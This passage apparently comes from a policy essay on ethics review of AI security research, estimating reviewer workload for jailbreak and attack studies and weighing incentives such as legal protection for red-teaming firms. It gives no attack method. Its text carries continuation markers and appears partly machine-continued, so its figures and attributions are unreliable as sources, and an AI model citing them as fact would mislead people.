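Stanford's panel takes one to two weeks to exchange comments with the researchers. With two readers for each of the 35 small grants, the first round required at least 70 readings. Fifteen panel members sharing the work equally would each have had about five readings, plus the meeting. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff could screen out about half the proposals before the faculty saw them. The burden on applicants was light, and none of the interviewees wanted a shorter statement.

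Waeiss and colleagues concede that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a lot of academics' labour and can delay grants, and they fear that a larger system would turn into a perfunctory checklist. Twente's board had fewer cases, since security projects were a fraction of those it received. It had difficulty with some findings that affected tens of thousands of systems, far more than a researcher can notify by hand.

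There are no published figures for the federated boards, but their workload can be roughly estimated. If a network reviewed 100 AI attack studies a year, and two people each spent three hours on every plan and three on every manuscript, the reviews would take 1,200 hours. That is seven or eight months of full-time work for one person, not counting the central office. A group of universities could afford this, but would find it harder to recruit enough reviewers who understand jailbreaks and have no ties to the companies involved.

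Even a two-week delay could matter to a firm that, like Cisco, wants to publish while a new model is in the news. A board could avoid much of the delay by approving a standard method once. A firm that runs the same test on every new model would then need to return to the board only if it changed the method or found something unusually dangerous.

### Why a private firm might agree

Cisco and HiddenLayer don't need Stanford grants, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make review a condition of something else its researchers want, such as permission to hire staff or interns. They argue that this would protect the company's reputation and prepare it for future regulation. In their survey, 73% of researchers thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. But a review that management controls is still self-assessment, and management could drop it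 for a profitable jailbreak.

The federated boards' certificate could give firms a better reason to seek review if someone demands it. Conferences might demand it, but a firm that publishes on its own website can ignore them. Customers could require a certificate before hiring a red-teaming firm, but they suffer little when its publications endanger other people.

The strongest incentive would probably be legal protection. Firms that attack commercial chatbots often risk breaking the terms of service, and AI companies could promise not to sue or ban anyone who follows a plan certified by an independent board. Longpre and colleagues similarly proposed that universities approve researchers in advance. In 2023, Twente was working on a comparable arrangement that would protect its own researchers from legal consequences if they followed the university's disclosure procedure. A small firm could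 easily find such protection worth a two-week wait.

The AI companies would have to accept certificates from boards they did not choose, even for research that embarrasses them. In return, they could reasonably insist that the protection end if a firm publishes without the second review. This arrangement would not have restrained MedSec, which tested second-hand equipment and made its money from the share price.
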